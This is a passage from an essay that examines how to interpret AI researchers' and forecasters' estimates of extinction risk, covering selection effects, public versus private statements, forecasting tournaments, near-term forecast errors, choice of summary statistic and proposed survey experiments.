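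A University College London team conducted the other large survey of AI researchers, questioning 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked researchers in industry, academia and government an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) that researchers are mostly not concerned about this threat.

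This is compatible with the results from AI Impacts, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, name false information as the greatest worry and still expect AI to do more good than harm. AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed forms, though AI Impacts has an obvious interest in the comparison.

Selection can produce much larger differences than any of these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before the event, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The study lists as possible reasons the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, two years of progress in AI, and the audience's choice to attend. Few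 of them can have had careers that depended on their answers.

The same process could make worried people the majority of a profession. Suppose 5% of computer science students put the risk at 40% and the rest put it at 2%, and the worried students are 20 times as likely to go into AI safety research. They would then make up 51% of the field, so the field's median estimate would be 40%, compared with 2% among the students, although nobody had lied or changed their mind.

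Researchers could separate selection from self-interest by asking students to estimate AI risk before they choose a job and again some years later. If selection explains why safety researchers give higher estimates, those who join the field will already have given high estimates as students. If their estimates rise only after they join, the cause could be a new financial interest or what they learned in the field.

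Surveys about policy are even harder to interpret. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That seems to go against the interests of people who develop AI for a living. But an official learns from it only which policy the researchers want, and two researchers who want the same policy can hold very different beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is.

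### In public and in private

Several AI researchers gave high estimates of extinction risk under their own names in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of these estimates beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

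The estimates from Irving and Williams are far above the medians in the anonymous surveys. However, the people who spoke up were presumably more worried than the colleagues who kept quiet. They also weren't answering the same question as the survey respondents, since Irving gave no time limit in the statement cited and Williams attached a condition. Testing whether publicity changes estimates would require asking the same people the same question both publicly and anonymously.

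Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says publicity makes stated estimates of AI risk less alarming. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear when he talks to them. If he is right, they understate the risk in public to protect their reputations, much as Brysse and colleagues suspected some climate scientists of doing.

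His account is weak evidence, because it comes from one person and a private expression of fear isn't a probability. It does fit the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI experts signed in 2023. According to the statement's introduction, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the short statement is meant to help them do so.

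If the charge of alarmism were true, people would sound frightened in public and calm in private. Traders' messages revealed a similar gap between public and private statements in the Libor scandal. The people who accused AI companies in 2026 of spreading fear don't seem to have produced any such messages.

### What long discussions changed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without converging. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers rewarded accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive written arguments. For long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting one another's answers.

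The tournament's rewards didn't test whether forecasters were honest about extinction, because none of them depended on being right about the year 2100. A prize for persuasion might even attract people who enjoy defending a position. Comparing the specialists' 3% with the 5% from AI Impacts doesn't test honesty either, because only the tournament limited its question to extinction and set a deadline.

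In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, another of the institute's projects, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the disagreement. They brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

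The participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. A sincere forecaster whose view rests on many separate considerations would give that answer, but so would someone determined not to change their mind.

When asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. This result is harder to explain as a defence of fixed positions, because people who only wanted to make AI look safe would have had little reason to say 30%. But a distant danger puts less pressure on today's governments, so giving a high estimate may not have weakened the sceptics' position much.

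Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in which panelists forecast when a scenario of rapid AI progress might arrive and how AI would affect the United States over 20 years. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show when someone's estimate changes, which a survey with new respondents each time cannot.

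In an early question, the panel's experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after a critic objected. The average doesn't give that probability, because an expert who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will.

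### Whose near-term forecasts were wrong

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner than forecasts of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Both estimates were far too low, but the specialists gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

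*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing company hype.

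Some of the most worried forecasters predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. At that rate, a development they had expected within 12 months would take about 18. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, based on newer data.

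These errors help to separate sincere forecasters from strategic ones. Someone who exaggerates only where nobody can check would make careful predictions about the next year and alarming ones about the end of the century. Kokotajlo overestimated how fast AI would progress in his checkable forecasts, as one would expect from someone who sincerely believes that powerful AI is close. The superforecasters expected slow progress even when they were rewarded for accuracy, and they also estimated the risk to be low. In both cases, the long-run estimates look like part of a consistent view of AI.

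The match isn't proof, because a campaigner might publish an overconfident timetable to create urgency. Someone who forecasts AI's abilities well can also be wrong about its dangers, for example by misjudging whether people will keep such systems under control.

Company leaders have a financial reason to promise fast progress, and they did forecast faster progress than occurred. But the error was small, and optimism about their own work would also explain it.

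### One set of answers, several headlines

An organisation that publishes a survey chooses the headline figure, and that choice can matter more than any exaggeration by the respondents. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the version of the AI Impacts question about AI advances in general. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the spread of their answers. The last column of the table shows the spending under the earlier rule of $10 million per percentage point.

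| Figure | Estimated risk | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0% | $0 |
| Median | 5% | $50 million |
| Mean | 16.2% | $162 million |
| 95th percentile | 70% | $700 million |

A newspaper could report any of the last three figures as what AI researchers think, and the largest is 14 times the smallest. The choice matters this much because the researchers disagree widely. When 241 AI language models were asked the same question in the same study, their median answer was 10.0% and the 95th percentile was 15.8%. With answers that close together, a cautious official and a moderate one would spend similar amounts.

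The results of surveys about dates depend even more on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts collects a few pairs of years and probabilities from each person. An analyst then has to use judgment both to fit a full curve to each person's pairs and to combine the curves. Lifland and Kokotajlo faced a similar choice when they graded their scenario. Their 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while the median over individual predictions was 84%.

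The spread of the researchers' answers also provides a rough test for bunching at the extremes. If all 1,321 had answered strategically, expecting their estimates to be averaged, nearly all would have reported zero or 100%. To produce the mean of 16.2%, about 16% would have said 100% and the rest zero, giving a median of zero and a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. The actual median was 5% and the standard deviation was 23 points, so most researchers evidently didn't answer that way.

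At least one respondent in twenty answered zero. Some may have wanted to lower the average, but a researcher who believes the chance is one in 10,000 might also type 0 on a form that seems meant for whole numbers.

The mean also does not depend on a few extreme answers. About 5% of respondents answered 70% or more. Excluding them would lower the mean to between 11.8% and 13.4%, depending on how far above 70% their answers were, which is still more than twice the median.

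Exaggeration would affect the median even less. When AI Impacts pools the three versions of the question, the 45th percentile and the median are both 5%. So even if one respondent in twenty had privately believed the risk was close to zero but reported a high number, the median of honest answers would still have been 5%.

This test is easy to pass, however, because the respondents had little to gain by exaggerating. One person who switches from zero to 100% moves the mean of 1,321 answers by less than 0.08 percentage points, and AI Impacts didn't tell respondents that any official would act on the result. People who answer honestly in a survey like this might still exaggerate on a panel of five that sets a budget.

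### Which of the signs anyone has tested

Survey data provide at least a rough test of only two of the signs, bunching and career interests. The answers aren't piled up at the ends of the scale, and the median estimate is at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. The evidence on how public and private estimates differ is mostly Coxon's account, which points towards understatement. No published experiment seems to have varied only the reward for accuracy, or only the decision rule, while AI experts estimated the risk of extinction.

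AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, and it could also, for example, tell a random half of respondents that their names will appear beside their answers. Paying respondents for accuracy would work only on questions about the next year or two, but it could show whether company staff, campaigners and sceptics change their forecasts when money is at stake.

The organisers could test whether the decision rule affects answers by telling half the respondents that an official will act on the mean answer and the other half that the official will use the median. Strategic respondents should give more extreme answers under the mean. If answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, about 330 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups' average answers. A survey of 1,321 people is easily large enough for that, but a panel of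 50 could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more.

Overstatement and understatement could cancel out in those averages, so the organisers should also compare how widely the answers spread. The respondents would have to believe that a real decision depended on their answers, so the organisers would probably need to find an official willing to use the answers that way.
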